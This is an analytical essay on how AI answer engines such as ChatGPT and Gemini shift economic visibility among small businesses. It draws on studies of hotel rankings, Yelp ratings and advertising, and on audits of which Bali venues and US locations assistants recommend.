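# How AI answer engines may redistribute economic visibility among small businesses

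## What changes when a list of results becomes a written answer?

An answer engine replies to a question with written text, usually based on a web search, instead of a list of links. The term covers chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, as well as two features of Google's search engine. AI Overviews are written summaries that appear on some results pages, and AI Mode is a conversational search in which the answer replaces the usual page. When people ask these systems where to eat or whom to call about a leaking pipe, the reply typically names a handful of businesses.

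Replacing a list of results with a written answer affects a small business's economic visibility, meaning how far its presence in search results and answers turns into income. An engine first shows the business to someone, who considers it, perhaps by looking up its reviews or opening hours, then chooses it over the alternatives and spends money there. A business can do well at one of these steps and badly at the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask for a cafe in a month and one cafe appears in 300 of the answers. If 60 of those people look it up, 15 visit and each spends $8, the month's exposure brought in $120, or less if some of the 15 would have gone there anyway.

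Most evidence covers only one step between a business appearing in an AI answer and a customer buying from it. Audits measure exposure by counting the names in an assistant's answers, traffic studies count clicks, and surveys record what people remember doing. The numbers can fall sharply from one step to the next. In Yext's *2026 Consumer Search Behaviors Report* (2026), 75% of AI users rated their trust in AI recommendations of local businesses at four or five out of five, yet only 5% moved directly from an AI answer to a purchase. Near Media's *Start with Google, Alexa+ Local, SEO v. AEO, Local AI Varies* cites a consumer survey by BrightLocal, a company that sells local marketing tools, in which 18% were comfortable contacting a business straight from an AI answer. The rest wanted to look further, typically on Google, for reviews, directions or contact details.

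### One question, two routes

When someone types "a quiet cafe to work in near me" into an ordinary Google search, Google estimates their location and returns a ranked page of results. The local pack, a map with a short list of nearby businesses, appears near the top. It usually lists three businesses, each with its star rating and opening hours. Ordinary links follow, perhaps to a newspaper's guide to laptop-friendly cafes or a forum thread. The person can open the map to see dozens more places, search the reviews for the word "quiet" and judge the room from photographs. Although Google ranks the results, the user still does most of the comparing.

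An assistant handles the same words in several steps. It first needs a location, because "near me" names no place. The app may pass along the user's location, or the user may have mentioned it earlier in the conversation. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *Location, Location, Generation*, sent 300 questions to ChatGPT and Gemini through their developer interfaces to see how answers vary by place. When they supplied no location, ChatGPT replied to 63% of the "near me" questions by asking for a ZIP code or city. That share fell to 4% when they supplied one.

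The model then writes its own search queries rather than simply forwarding the user's sentence. When a user in Boise asked about "credit unions in my area", ChatGPT searched for "credit unions Boise Idaho area branches near Boise Idaho". When given a location, it included the place in all of its "near me" searches. For the cafe, the query might combine the neighbourhood with words like "quiet" and "wifi". The search system behind the model also favours results from the user's area, even when the query names no place. For example, when a user in Boise asked when to plant tomatoes, ChatGPT answered with a page from Oregon State University's extension service. An assistant with access to map data can look up listings as well as web pages.

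The candidates come from the results of that search, so a cafe missing from them has little chance of a mention. In US cities, 79% of ChatGPT's "near me" answers cited a source that named the city or state. Chen and Koudas conclude that a local business becomes visible through the pages such searches find, such as local directories and review sites, rather than through national rankings. Near Media's *ChatGPT Local Results Now Feature a Knowledge Panel* likewise found that ChatGPT's restaurant and home-service results often drew on third-party sources and directories.

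The pool can therefore differ considerably from the one behind Google's local pack. In *Nearly Half of Consumers are Asking AI for Business Recommendations*, BrightLocal's chief executive, Myles Anderson, argues that ChatGPT cannot access Google's reviews. If so, a cafe with 400 Google reviews and no presence elsewhere could top the local pack and never enter ChatGPT's pool. Anderson's company gains if owners worry about this, but the mechanism is plausible. Many small firms also provide little information for either kind of system to use. According to BrightLocal's annual study, *Local Consumer Review Survey 2026* (Murphy, 2026), just 40% of local businesses have a dedicated website, and 35% of small and medium-sized businesses have a Google Business Profile, the listing that feeds Google's map. Owners can now claim a profile in ChatGPT too, and according to OpenAI's *Businesses in ChatGPT*,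 the assistant "may use" the details they enter.

The model selects a few names from the pool. This step is the hardest to observe from outside. BrightLocal notes that even when an assistant lists its sources, the reasoning behind its picks is not always clear. On the results page, the user could judge from photographs whether a cafe was quiet, but the model probably has no grounds for picking a cafe unless some retrieved text describes it as quiet or at least mentions people working there.

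The written text comes last, often with a sentence or two about each cafe and a reason for recommending it. ChatGPT may add cards or panels with details of each business. The user can ask for more names, but the screen doesn't show how many other cafes there were, whereas a map still shows the cafe in fifth place.

### Grounding

Engineers use "grounding" to mean supplying a model with retrieved data, such as web pages or map listings, on which to base its answer. Without it, a model has only the statistical patterns it learned in training from a very large body of text collected up to some date. Those patterns are a poor basis for choosing a cafe. The model has no information about a cafe that opened after that date, and it may still recommend one that has since closed. It will also have much less information about a corner cafe mentioned on a handful of web pages than about a brand with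 thousands of mentions.

Answer engines do not always ground their answers in search results. Chen and Koudas made search optional for ChatGPT. When given a location, it searched before answering all of the "near me" questions, but only 67% of the questions whose answers depend on place in some other way, such as the sales tax on a car. It searched for 49% of the questions with no local element, such as the best robot vacuum. The cafe owner therefore competes mainly through pages that the engine retrieves. A small vacuum manufacturer also depends on what the model learned in training, because ChatGPT answered about half of the questions with no local element without searching.

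Retrieval can also bring back material for the wrong place. When ChatGPT had no location and searched anyway, it relied on national sources, and only 11% of its "near me" answers named any place in the United States. Gemini took the user's country from the network connection and never included a city in its search queries. Both results come from developer interfaces and small models, and the consumer apps may well have more information about the user's location.

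### Is it really a single answer?

People in the search industry often describe the shift as going from many results to one. Southern (2026) is more careful, writing in *AI Assistants Are Choosing Local Businesses For Your Customers* that assistants narrow local searches "to a few names". The site that published the article was also advertising a webinar on how ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews "choose a single local recommendation".

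For typed questions, "a few names" is the better description. In Chen and Koudas' test, ChatGPT's answers to "near me" questions named 4.3 businesses, brands or products on average. The figure is approximate because a language model did the counting, and 29 of the 36 lists the researchers checked by hand were fully correct. Still, 4.3 is more than the three businesses in a typical local pack. If the written answer shows people fewer businesses, that is mostly because it leaves out what used to surround the pack, such as the larger map one tap away and the ordinary links underneath.

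The businesses named also change from one request to the next. Two identical "near me" requests shared only 23% of their names, which for lists of this length means one or two in common. Two neighbours who ask the same question on the same evening may get largely different cafes. Across a town, an assistant can therefore name more businesses than appear in any single answer, although it can also leave some out every time.

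A "single answer" is more realistic where the format leaves no room for a list. Listening to a spoken reply that describes five cafes is tedious, so there is pressure to cut it to one or two. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, repeats a figure of 250 million weekly users for ChatGPT's voice feature, though that covers conversation on any subject. Agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks such as booking a table, narrow the choice further, because a booking goes to one restaurant and a user who hands over the whole task may never see the other options.

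### How many people ask an assistant

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT* reported that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. The true number may be lower. According to a footnote in a 2025 study by researchers at OpenAI and several universities, cited in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, the company counted logged-in users by account and other visitors by browser cookie. Someone who has two accounts, or who visits from a phone and a laptop without logging in, can be counted twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way, and there is no reliable public estimate of the number of distinct people.

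Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said the same month that its "search-like queries" had reached about a fifth of Google's volume. Fry counts any question that sends the assistant to the web as a search, so a query about a share price counts as much as one about a plumber. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* noted that OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison. Graphite's *Five Percent*, an outside source, also estimates ChatGPT's share of search-related traffic at 20% worldwide, but at only 12% in the United States. It also found that total use of search, counting search engines and assistants together, rose by 26% worldwide between 2024 and 2025, while use of Google did not fall. At least some of the questions people ask assistants therefore seem to add to Google searches rather than replace them.

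None of these figures is specific to choosing local businesses. The most widely cited figure on that comes from BrightLocal's survey of 1,002 US adults, published in February 2026. Murphy reports that 45% had used ChatGPT or another generative AI tool for local business recommendations, up from 6% a year earlier. AI tools ranked third, behind Google and Facebook. Over the same period, the share using Google for reviews fell from 83% to 71%. Some of the more than sevenfold rise in AI use may reflect AI features appearing inside products that people already used, since 23% of respondents had used Google's AI Mode, compared with 31% who had asked ChatGPT for a business recommendation in the past 12 months.

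The 45% is a share of people, but *AI Tools Now Drive Almost Half of Local Business Discovery, BrightLocal Finds* (Tabuena) misreads it as a share of all discovery. Someone who asked ChatGPT about a dentist once in March and made forty other local searches on Google that year counts toward the 45% just as much as someone who asks an assistant every day. Yext uses a somewhat tighter definition, counting anyone who used a chat tool for local search at least once in the past month, but it also counts people rather than searches.

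A later BrightLocal survey, conducted in July 2026 with 1,227 US consumers according to EMARKETER's *Consumers are starting local searches on Google, then scattering*, comes closer to actual searches. EMARKETER's *Google holds local search dominance as consumers compare sources before buying* reports that 52% began on Google Search and 9% on Google Maps, leaving 39% who started on any other channel. At some point in their latest local search, 71% used Google, 30% used social media and 23% used AI tools. Three-quarters used several channels in one search, so many of those who consulted an AI tool presumably used Google as well. The categories also overlap, because a person who reads an AI Overview may think of it simply as Google.

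Assistants now play a part in roughly a quarter of local searches in the United States, usually as one source among several. The share will vary with a business's clientele, so a cafe popular with young professionals has more at stake than a shop selling hearing aids. In BrightLocal's February survey, 64% of adults aged 30 to 44 had asked an AI tool for a business recommendation in the past year, compared with 24% of those over 60. L.E.K. Consulting's *Thanks to AI, Consumers Are Arriving at Brand and Retailer Sites* (2026) found a similar decline with age for shopping in general, from 42% of millennials to 13% of baby boomers.

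### Measuring who is named

Research on recommendations leans on a few statistics, which are easier to follow with small invented examples.

The **Gini coefficient** measures inequality, from 0 when everyone has the same to near 1 when one party has everything. If five cafes receive 100 mentions between them, split 60, 20, 10, 10 and 0, the coefficient is 0.52. This is the average gap in mentions when each cafe is compared with all five, including itself, divided by twice the average number of mentions. Without the cafe that has no mentions, the coefficient drops to 0.40, so a study limited to businesses the assistant named will make the distribution seem more equal than it is.

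**Jaccard overlap** is the number of names two lists share, divided by the number of distinct names across both. If two answers each list four cafes and have two in common, they contain six distinct names, so the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33, even though half of each list matches.

An **odds ratio** measures how strongly a factor is associated with an outcome. Suppose 20 of 100 cafes with a website appear in an assistant's answers, and 10 of 100 cafes without one do. The odds are 20 to 80 (0.25) and 10 to 90 (about 0.11), so the odds ratio is 2.25; a ratio of 1 would mean no association. When the outcome is common, the odds ratio can be much larger than the ratio of the two percentages. If 80 of 100 cafes with a website appeared, and 40 of 100 without one, twice as many cafes with websites would appear, but the odds ratio would be 6. Neither number would prove that websites caused the difference,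 since cafes with websites may also have more reviews.

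## How much do search rank and reviews already move a small seller's sales?

Before AI answer engines, people looking for a business online relied on ranked lists and star ratings. Economists have measured how much both affect sales, mainly for hotels and restaurants. Their results are a baseline for estimating how much a small business might gain from appearing in an AI answer, or lose by being left out.

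### Why rank and sales are hard to separate

Suppose the first hotel listed on a booking site sells 40 rooms a week and the tenth sells 10. Some of the gap comes from the first hotel's position, because people start reading at the top. But the travel booking site Expedia orders hotels by how likely it predicts travellers are to click on or book them, based on features such as price, quality and past sales. A hotel that travellers like therefore rises up the list, and it would probably outsell its neighbours wherever it was listed.

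Economists use "position effect" to mean the change in clicks or sales that a higher search rank causes when the seller's quality stays the same. Comparing the first and tenth results on a hotel site overstates this effect because better hotels tend to rank higher. Researchers can adjust for differences they observe, such as price and star rating, but the site's algorithm may also use information they cannot see. The most reliable way to measure the effect is to show hotels in random order and record what people click and book.

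### A hotel list in random order

In *The Power of Rankings*, a University of Chicago doctoral dissertation, Ursu (2016) analysed 166,036 hotel searches on Expedia from November 2012 to June 2013. Expedia listed the hotels at random in 31% of these searches and used its normal ranking in the rest. The data cover the first page of results, which had 27 hotels on average, and record each traveller's clicks and bookings.

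On a randomly ordered list, a hotel's position is unrelated to its quality, so a consistent difference in clicks between the top and the bottom must come from the position itself. Hotels in the top five positions had a click rate 6.2 percentage points higher than similar hotels in 21st position or lower. The advantage was 2.7 points for positions six to ten and 0.8 points for positions 16 to 20. These differences are large compared with the average click rate on a randomly ordered list, which was about 4%.

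Once travellers opened a hotel's page, they were equally likely to book whether they had found it near the top or far down the list. Under Expedia's normal ranking, however, hotels near the top received more clicks, and a larger share of those clicks led to bookings. Ursu attributes this difference to Expedia placing the most relevant hotels at the top, which makes rank appear to have a larger effect than it does.

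A higher position still brings a hotel more bookings, because it gets more clicks and the same share of them lead to bookings. Greminger (2021), in *Heterogeneous Position Effects and the Power of Rankings*, used the same data and estimated that each step down the list cut a hotel's chance of a booking by about 0.012 percentage points. The average listing led to a booking only about 0.3% of the time, so dropping ten places would lose an average hotel roughly two-fifths of its bookings.

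People may look less often at hotels further down the page because they assume the site puts the best ones first, or because they tire of scrolling. Ursu used Expedia's advertisements to help tell these explanations apart. On most pages, Expedia reserved the fifth place and a few lower ones for discounted offers for an unnamed hotel. When such an offer appeared, the fifth-ranked hotel moved down to sixth place on the screen but kept its rank among the hotels. It drew fewer clicks there, which suggests that the effort of looking further itself reduces clicks.

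The 2018 journal version of *The Power of Rankings* estimates the average position effect at $1.92, using a model in which travellers weigh the likely benefit of looking at another hotel against the effort. Moving a hotel down one place discourages people from looking at it roughly as much as an extra cost of $1.92 would. The figure does not measure the additional income a hotel earns from moving up. The average room in the data cost about $160 a night, so moving one place has a small effect, though the effects add up over a long list. Earlier studies without random rankings produced estimates as high as $35. The estimate also depends on the details of the model, since the one in the dissertation was $2.64.

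Expedia released only searches with at least one click, and it included a disproportionate number that ended in a booking. Travellers who glanced at a randomly ordered list and left are missing from the data, so the results may not hold for everyone who saw one. Ursu argues that the comparison between positions is still valid, because the sampling affects the total number of clicks and bookings rather than how they are spread over the list.

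Moving up in the search results helps a hotel more if it already has the features that travellers value, such as a low price, a good location and a high star rating. Greminger compared hotels by these features. For a hotel near the bottom (the 10th percentile), moving up one place raised the click rate by around 0.08 percentage points. The gain was twice as large for the median hotel and more than three times as large for one near the top. The effect on bookings ranged from almost nothing to about 0.015 percentage points.

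Some studies of search advertising have found the reverse, that adverts which attract clicks in any position gain the least from a higher one. Greminger suggests that people often use a general search engine with a particular destination in mind, but use a hotel list to compare options. Someone who asks for a quiet cafe nearby is also comparing options, so the hotel results are probably the better guide.

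### Two restaurants on either side of a threshold

The effect of ratings is as hard to isolate as that of rank, since a restaurant with four and a half stars earns more than one with three partly because its food is better. Nobody can assign star ratings at random on a live review site, but Michael Luca, an economist at Harvard Business School, used Yelp's rounding as a substitute. Yelp averaged each restaurant's customer ratings and rounded to the nearest half star, so a restaurant with an average of 3.25 appeared with three and a half stars, while one with 3.24 appeared with three (The Harvard Crimson, 2011).

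If two restaurants have 100 reviews each and average 3.24 and 3.25 stars, one customer giving four stars instead of three accounts for the whole difference. The restaurants are almost certainly equally good, and which one has the higher average is close to random. But Yelp rounds ratings to the nearest half star, so it shows one restaurant with 3 stars and the other with 3.5.

Luca's *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011, last revised 2016) matched Yelp ratings with restaurant revenues from the Washington State Department of Revenue. Yelp rounded each restaurant's average rating to the nearest half star, so the display changed from 3 stars to 3.5 at an average of 3.25. Revenue should rise gradually with the unrounded average, because better restaurants tend to earn more. If it also jumps at 3.25, where only the displayed stars change, the display is the likely cause. This method, called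 a regression discontinuity design, usually applies only to cases close to the threshold, but Yelp's scale had a threshold every half star, so every restaurant was within a quarter star of one.

Luca found that an extra star raised revenue by 5 to 9%. Crossing a rounding threshold adds only half a star to the displayed rating, so it should raise revenue by about half as much, or $25,000 to $45,000 a year for a restaurant that takes in $1 million. The estimate depends on owners being unable to push their own restaurants over a threshold, which fake reviews could let them do.

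Luca found this effect only for independent restaurants, not for chains. This is probably because diners already know what to expect from a chain, so another half star adds little. Diners also responded more strongly when ratings contained more information, such as when a restaurant had more reviews.

*Learning from the Crowd* (Anderson and Magruder, 2012) applied the same method to restaurant reservations. Its data covered table availability at 328 San Francisco restaurants between 6 and 8 pm (The Village Voice, *Turns Out, Yelp Ratings Really Matter to Customers*). An extra half star made restaurants sell out 19 percentage points more often, an increase of 49%. The effect was larger for restaurants that diners had little other information about. PhocusWire's *The power of reviews* reports a 27% increase for that group, which fits the other results only if it means percentage points.

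An effect of 19 points is compatible with a revenue gain of a few per cent because one study measures how often tables sell out and the other measures revenue. A restaurant with two free tables at seven o'clock needs only two more parties to sell out, which barely changes its revenue for the day. Revenue is the better guide to what a rating is worth to the owner, while sold-out tables show that the extra demand arrives even at the busiest hours.

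Both studies isolate the effect of the display by comparing restaurants on either side of the threshold, where the food and the reviews are much the same and only Yelp's summary differs. A platform can thus change a restaurant's income by several per cent just by changing how it condenses reviews, and an AI answer condenses them much further.

### Reviews in place of a brand

If reviews help diners judge an unfamiliar restaurant, a well-known name should lose some of its advantage. Luca found that chains' share of the restaurant market fell as Yelp use spread. This finding does not rely on the rounding rule, so other changes in the restaurant trade may have contributed to the decline.

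Hollenbeck (2018), in *Online Reputation Mechanisms and the Decreasing Value of Chain Affiliation*, combined monthly tax records for 5,265 Texas hotels with 1.44 million reviews from TripAdvisor and Priceline. Between 2000 and 2015, chain hotels earned on average 25.1% more per available room than otherwise identical independents. This premium fell from 31.8% at the start of the period to 19.3% at the end, a drop of about two-fifths, although the paper's abstract puts it at over half.

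The premium could have shrunk for several reasons, such as booking websites making independent hotels easier to find. Hollenbeck therefore tested whether a hotel earned more in the month after it had accumulated more reviews, and found that only independents did. Independents, but not chains, also earned more after their reviews became longer, more varied in wording or more recent.

Busy hotels also attract more reviews, which could produce this pattern even if the reviews had no effect. To check, Hollenbeck used two changes in TripAdvisor's rules, which set a minimum review length of 100 characters in 2009 and doubled it in 2012. The changes affected how much information reviews contained but were unrelated to demand for any particular hotel. The main result held, although this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment.

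Low-quality independent hotels and those in small or rural markets gained most from additional reviews. A traveller booking a cheap motel in an unfamiliar town has a considerable risk of a bad night, and choosing a chain used to be one of the few ways to reduce it. Together, the results from Texas hotels, Washington restaurants and San Francisco reservations indicate that reviews matter most when customers have little other information.

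Many of the words most typical of chain hotel reviews also referred to highways and airports, whereas reviews of independents were more likely to include "historic", "quaint" or "charm".

Reviews can also hurt independents. According to UBC Sauder, a Canadian business school, a study of restaurants in Texas cities by its economist Limin Fang found that online reviews changed the fortunes of independents "for better and for worse", especially near highway exits, where many customers are passing through. Anenberg, Kuang and Kung (2018) used Yelp data to show that restaurants with poor reviews were more likely to close. In their simulations, learning from reviews raised the average quality of restaurants by 0.25 Yelp stars in large markets and 0.11 in small ones. Reviews thus moved some money from bad independents to good ones, rather than from chains to independents in general.

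### Moving restaurants to the top of the page

A large experiment on Yelp directly measured what small businesses gain when many more people see them, which hotel rankings and restaurant star ratings show only indirectly. In *Which Firms Gain from Digital Advertising?*, Dai, Kim and Luca (2023) randomly chose 7,209 of 18,294 restaurants that had not been advertising on the site. From August to October 2015, Yelp gave the chosen restaurants its standard advertising package, which normally cost $400 a month, for free. When someone searched for, say, Italian food nearby, Yelp could show one of these restaurants in a single slot above the ordinary results, with a yellow "Ad" label.

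The effect shrank with each step towards a purchase. Views of the restaurants' Yelp pages rose by 19%, requests for directions by 14%, and phone calls and visits to the restaurants' own websites by about 7% each. New reviews rose by 5%, which suggests that more people ate there. The researchers had data on online orders and reservations for only some of the restaurants, too few to detect a small change. Page views, calls and the other measures fell back as soon as the advertising stopped.

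Dai and colleagues estimate that a page view from an advert was 46% less likely than an ordinary one to lead to a call, a request for directions or a website visit. They suggest that some people clicked by mistake, or that the adverts showed the restaurant to people it suited less well. On Expedia's random lists, however, a click near the top was worth as much as one further down. Extra visibility does not always bring equally interested customers, and their interest may depend heavily on how well the platform matches the business to the request.

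The gains varied widely between types of restaurant. The table gives them in standard deviations, a unit based on how much restaurants differed from one another before the experiment. "Leads" are calls, requests for directions and website visits combined.

| Restaurants | Gain in page views | Gain in leads |
|---|---|---|
| Independents | 0.095 | 0.049 |
| Local chains | 0.095 | 0.053 |
| National chains | 0.044 | 0.023 |
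| Rated 3 stars or lower | 0.071 | 0.021 |
| Rated above 4 stars | 0.097 | 0.062 |
| Least-visited quarter on Yelp | 0.054 | 0.022 |
| Most-visited tenth on Yelp | 0.133 | 0.102 |

Independents gained about twice as much as national chains. A higher rating increased the gain for independents but made little difference for chains, as one would expect if diners mainly use reviews to judge restaurants they don't know.

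Restaurants already popular on Yelp also gained more than obscure ones, with nearly five times the increase in leads. Dai and colleagues suggest that adverts also remind people of places they already know, or bring new people to a page full of encouraging reviews and photographs. If adverts only introduced people to unfamiliar places, obscure restaurants should have gained most. However, the table counts additional views and leads rather than percentage growth. Obscure restaurants start with so few that a small increase could still be proportionally large.

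Yelp earns much of its revenue from such adverts and supplied the data and engineering support for the study. All three researchers have consulted for technology companies, including Yelp, though they state that neither their pay nor their freedom to publish depended on the results. Random assignment makes the measured increases hard to dispute. The estimated 88% return on advertising costs is much less certain, because the researchers had to guess the value of each lead.

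### Different platforms, different winners

A restaurant's rank and rating also depend on which platform people use. Li and Hecht (2020), in *3 Stars on Yelp, 4 Stars on Google Maps*, compared 21,841 restaurants in seven US metropolitan areas. The same restaurants averaged 3.5 stars on Yelp and 4.2 on Google Maps. Chains were rated 1.1 stars higher on Google than on Yelp, and independents 0.6 higher. The average chain restaurant trailed the average independent by a full star on Yelp but by only 0.4 on Google.

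The researchers then ranked the restaurants in each area by rating, marking down those with few reviews. In five of the seven areas, the top ten for Yelp and the top ten for Google had one restaurant in common, a Jaccard overlap of 0.05. These were the researchers' own rankings, so they also searched for "restaurants near me" on both platforms. The resulting lists of ten had between zero and four restaurants in common.

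Across all the restaurants, the two platforms' rankings had a correlation of 0.75, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The rankings broadly matched on which restaurants were good and which were bad, but differed on the ten best in a large city, probably because dozens of places have nearly identical scores. The top-ten lists overlapped more when there were fewer candidates. In Madison, Wisconsin, for example, the two lists for Chinese restaurants shared eight names.

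Such small differences matter more when the list is shorter. A restaurant that slips from 8th place to 15th on a long page loses some clicks, but it disappears if the list stops at ten. An assistant that relies on Yelp might therefore name largely different restaurants from one that relies on Google, even if both pick the highest rated. The Yelp-based assistant would also give independents a larger lead over chains.

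### From a ranked list to a few names

Reviews weakened one of the main advantages of chains by giving strangers a reason to choose an independent business they had never heard of. Rankings, however, concentrated attention on a few places at the top, so a cafe in 20th place gets little benefit from excellent reviews because hardly anyone opens them. An answer engine does the work of both, since it draws on what others have written about a business and determines whether the user hears of it. It could help independents further if it finds and uses detailed descriptions of them, or restore the advantage of famous names if it relies on how often a business appears across the web.

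The studies of lists and ratings do not show which is more likely, and their numbers do not transfer directly to written answers. Whether an answer names a business at all (entry) differs from how early it names it (order). The Expedia experiment concerns order, since every hotel stayed on the page and even those near the bottom received some clicks. A cafe that an assistant leaves out gets nothing from that answer, so adding up position effects of $1.92 would not give the cost of being left out.

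The finding that rank stops mattering after the click may not hold for AI assistants either. Expedia didn't explain its rankings, whereas an assistant usually gives a reason for each recommendation. That reason could still influence people while they look at the cafe's photographs, or persuade them to go without looking. People may also treat a mention as a judgement of quality, even though travellers seem to have neglected lower-ranked hotels because looking further took effort, rather than because they trusted the ranking.

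Most of the evidence comes from hotels and restaurants between 2000 and 2015. Someone with a burst pipe has little time to compare plumbers and may never need the same one again, so plumbers could depend more on being named first and less on their reviews. A restaurant can win a regular customer from a single recommendation, and a count of clicks would miss the repeat visits.

Finally, the experiments measure what one business gains when most of its competitors' visibility doesn't change. Dai and colleagues kept the share of advertised restaurants in Washington State low, at 2.3% in an average ZIP code, so that the adverts would not take too many customers from the restaurants used for comparison. An assistant that millions of people consult could change the visibility of every restaurant in a city at once. Much of one restaurant's gain might then be another's loss, and these experiments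 cannot measure the net gain for the city as a whole.

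## Which businesses do assistants name, and which never appear?

To find out which businesses an assistant leaves out, a researcher needs a list of every business it could have named. Most audits start instead from the names in the answers or from a selection of known brands, so they cannot count the businesses that no answer mentions. *Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026) starts from a census of 4,776 cafes, restaurants and bars in and around Canggu and Ubud, two tourist areas in Bali, Indonesia.

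Pitenin compiled the census from Google's map listings. Google returns at most 20 places per request, so a search could miss cafes where they are most crowded together. Whenever a search returned 20 places, Pitenin split the area into four smaller ones and searched again, down to a radius of 130 metres.

Pitenin then put 96 questions to four assistants with web search switched on: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity. The questions described eight kinds of customer, such as a remote worker who needs wifi, a couple planning a date and a family with small children. Each kind of customer had six wordings, each with a version for Canggu and one for Ubud. Over seven days the assistants gave 2,208 answers, containing 9,791 recommendations of venues in the census, or about 4.4 per answer.

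### How much of a market goes unnamed

Those recommendations went to 689 venues. The other 4,087, or 85.6% of the market, received none. Some of them are presumably tiny or barely in business, but even among venues with at least 50 Google ratings, 72.6% were never recommended.

Random recommendations would have left out far fewer venues. If each of the 9,791 recommendations had gone to a venue picked at random from the 4,776, the chance of any particular venue never being named would have been (1 − 1/4,776)^9,791, or about 13%. That would have left about 615 venues unnamed. Real requests do rule out some venues, since someone looking for a quiet place to discuss a contract wouldn't want most bars. Still, the assistants made enough recommendations to name every venue twice, but they named the same places repeatedly.

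Pitenin calls 85.6% a minimum, because the census misses some food stalls and hotel bars that assistants almost never name. Comparing the census with a list from the location-data company Foursquare suggests that the area has about 9,400 places to eat and drink, which would mean at least 92.6% went unnamed. But the rate also depends on the questions. None asked for sushi or pizza, for example, and a wider set would probably have produced more names. About 12% of the names in the answers matched nothing in the census, and some of these may be census venues under another spelling. Both problems would make the true rate lower, so 85.6% applies to this set of questions and is not a firm minimum for the market.

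No single venue dominated. Seniman Coffee in Ubud received the most recommendations, 1.9% of the total, and the top 25 venues together received 28.5%. The 1.9% share understates how often people would see Seniman Coffee, because each answer names several places and half the questions were about Canggu. The figures imply that it appeared in roughly one in six answers about Ubud. The Gini coefficient was 0.67 among the 689 named venues. Including the 4,087 venues that were never named raises it to about 0.95.

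Little-known brands outside the restaurant trade also tend not to appear. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) reports about 37,000 tests on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using 215 questions from buyers, mostly about software and services. The study covered 533 brands, sorted into five levels of prominence. Every category leader, such as Salesforce, appeared at least once in the search results or the answers, but 48% of specialist brands and 52% of regional ones, such as the payroll software company BrightPay, never did.

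The researchers chose which obscure brands to include and drew many of the specialists from recent intakes of a start-up programme. "About half" therefore applies only to their catalogue, and the share among small companies in general could be higher or lower. All four authors work for a company called Unusual, and the paper ends with marketing advice that varies with a brand's prominence.

Asking an assistant for more names may not help the missing businesses much. Jack and colleagues also ran 750 longer conversations in which a second AI model played the buyer and asked follow-up questions. Brands at every level appeared about as often as they had in single answers, because the simulated buyer mostly asked about brands that the first answer had named. A real customer who dislikes all the suggestions might push harder for alternatives.

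The best-known figure on local businesses is from SOCi's *2026 Local Visibility Index*, which found that ChatGPT recommended only 1.2% of about 350,000 US business locations. Gemini recommended 11.0% and Perplexity 7.4%. Locations appeared in Google's local pack 35.9% of the time. Search Engine Land's *AI local visibility is up to 30x harder than ranking in Google* based its headline on the gap between 1.2% and 35.9%.

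The index leaves out independent businesses. *In AI-Driven Discovery, Few Brands Are Chosen, Most Disappear* (Gramling, 2026), SOCi's own announcement, shows that the company sells visibility services to businesses with many branches. According to Near Media's *Local AI Study, AI Mode Onramp, G-Queries Down, Squandered Tech Trust*, SOCi created the index to rank franchises and other multi-location brands. It covers 2,751 of them, nearly all with 50 or more locations. When ChatGPT doesn't name a branch of a restaurant chain, it may well be naming an independent restaurant instead, so a low rate for chains could even be good for small businesses.

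The 1.2% is also hard to square with the rest of SOCi's report. The company asked each assistant for ten businesses of a given type in a given market, and counted a location as recommended if it came in the first five. The report gives separate results for three of the five industries it studied:

| Industry | Recommended by ChatGPT | In Google's local pack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 10.2% | 49.5% | 5 |
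| Restaurants | 5.3% | 24.3% | 5 |
| Financial services | 3.1% | 44.0% | 14 |
| All five industries | 1.2% | 35.9% | 30 |

All three industries are well above the overall figure of 1.2%. That average is possible only if the other two industries, local services and property management, had rates close to zero and made up at least three-fifths of the weight. SOCi does not explain the difference. For restaurant chains, the restaurant row is the better guide, and it suggests that they appear in the local pack about five times as often as in ChatGPT's first five.

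### What gets a business into an answer

A full census let Pitenin compare the venues that assistants named with those they never named. The analysis covered all 749 venues that an assistant had mentioned, favourably or not, and 620 others for comparison. It estimated how strongly each feature was associated with being recommended at all (entry). A second analysis, limited to answers that recommended at least two census venues, estimated how strongly the same features were associated with being named first (order).

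The table gives odds ratios. For a website, a listed price and a Foursquare entry, they compare venues with and without the feature. For everything else, they give the change for one standard deviation, a typical difference between venues. "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| Feature | Entry | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Own website | 1.92 | 1.33 |
| Number of Google reviews | 1.64 | 1.30 |
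| Price information on Google | 1.54 | 1.32 |
| Mentions on the web | 1.44 | 0.92 (n.s.) |
| Share of recent reviews | 1.41 (n.s.) | 1.01 (n.s.) |
| Number of review sites and blogs covering it | 0.90 (n.s.) | 1.23 |
| Star rating | 0.89 (n.s.) | 1.17 |
| Listed on Foursquare | 0.84 (n.s.) | 0.86 |

Assistants were more likely to name venues with a website, many reviews, a listed price and more mentions on the web. On average, a venue in this analysis appeared in fewer than 1% of the answers that could have included it. At rates this low, an odds ratio is nearly the same as a ratio of probabilities. If a cafe without a website appears in five of every 1,000 relevant answers, an otherwise similar cafe with a website would appear in nearly ten.

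Having a website has the highest odds ratio but is not necessarily the most important feature, because a venue either has a website or does not, while review counts vary widely. By the same estimates, a venue whose review count is two standard deviations above another's has 2.7 times the odds of appearing.

Venues with higher star ratings were not more likely to appear in the answers. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is 1.03, which rules out a strong positive link. But this estimate is for venues with the same number of reviews, the same web presence and so on. Good food brings in customers who write reviews and blog posts, so quality may still help a cafe appear in the answers indirectly.

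This pattern probably arises because an assistant with web search picks mainly from what its search returns. The assistants' citations in Bali fit this explanation. The website of a single venue, Finns Beach Club, received the most citations (5.3%), ahead of the regional guide The Honeycombers (3.9%) and TripAdvisor (2.3%).

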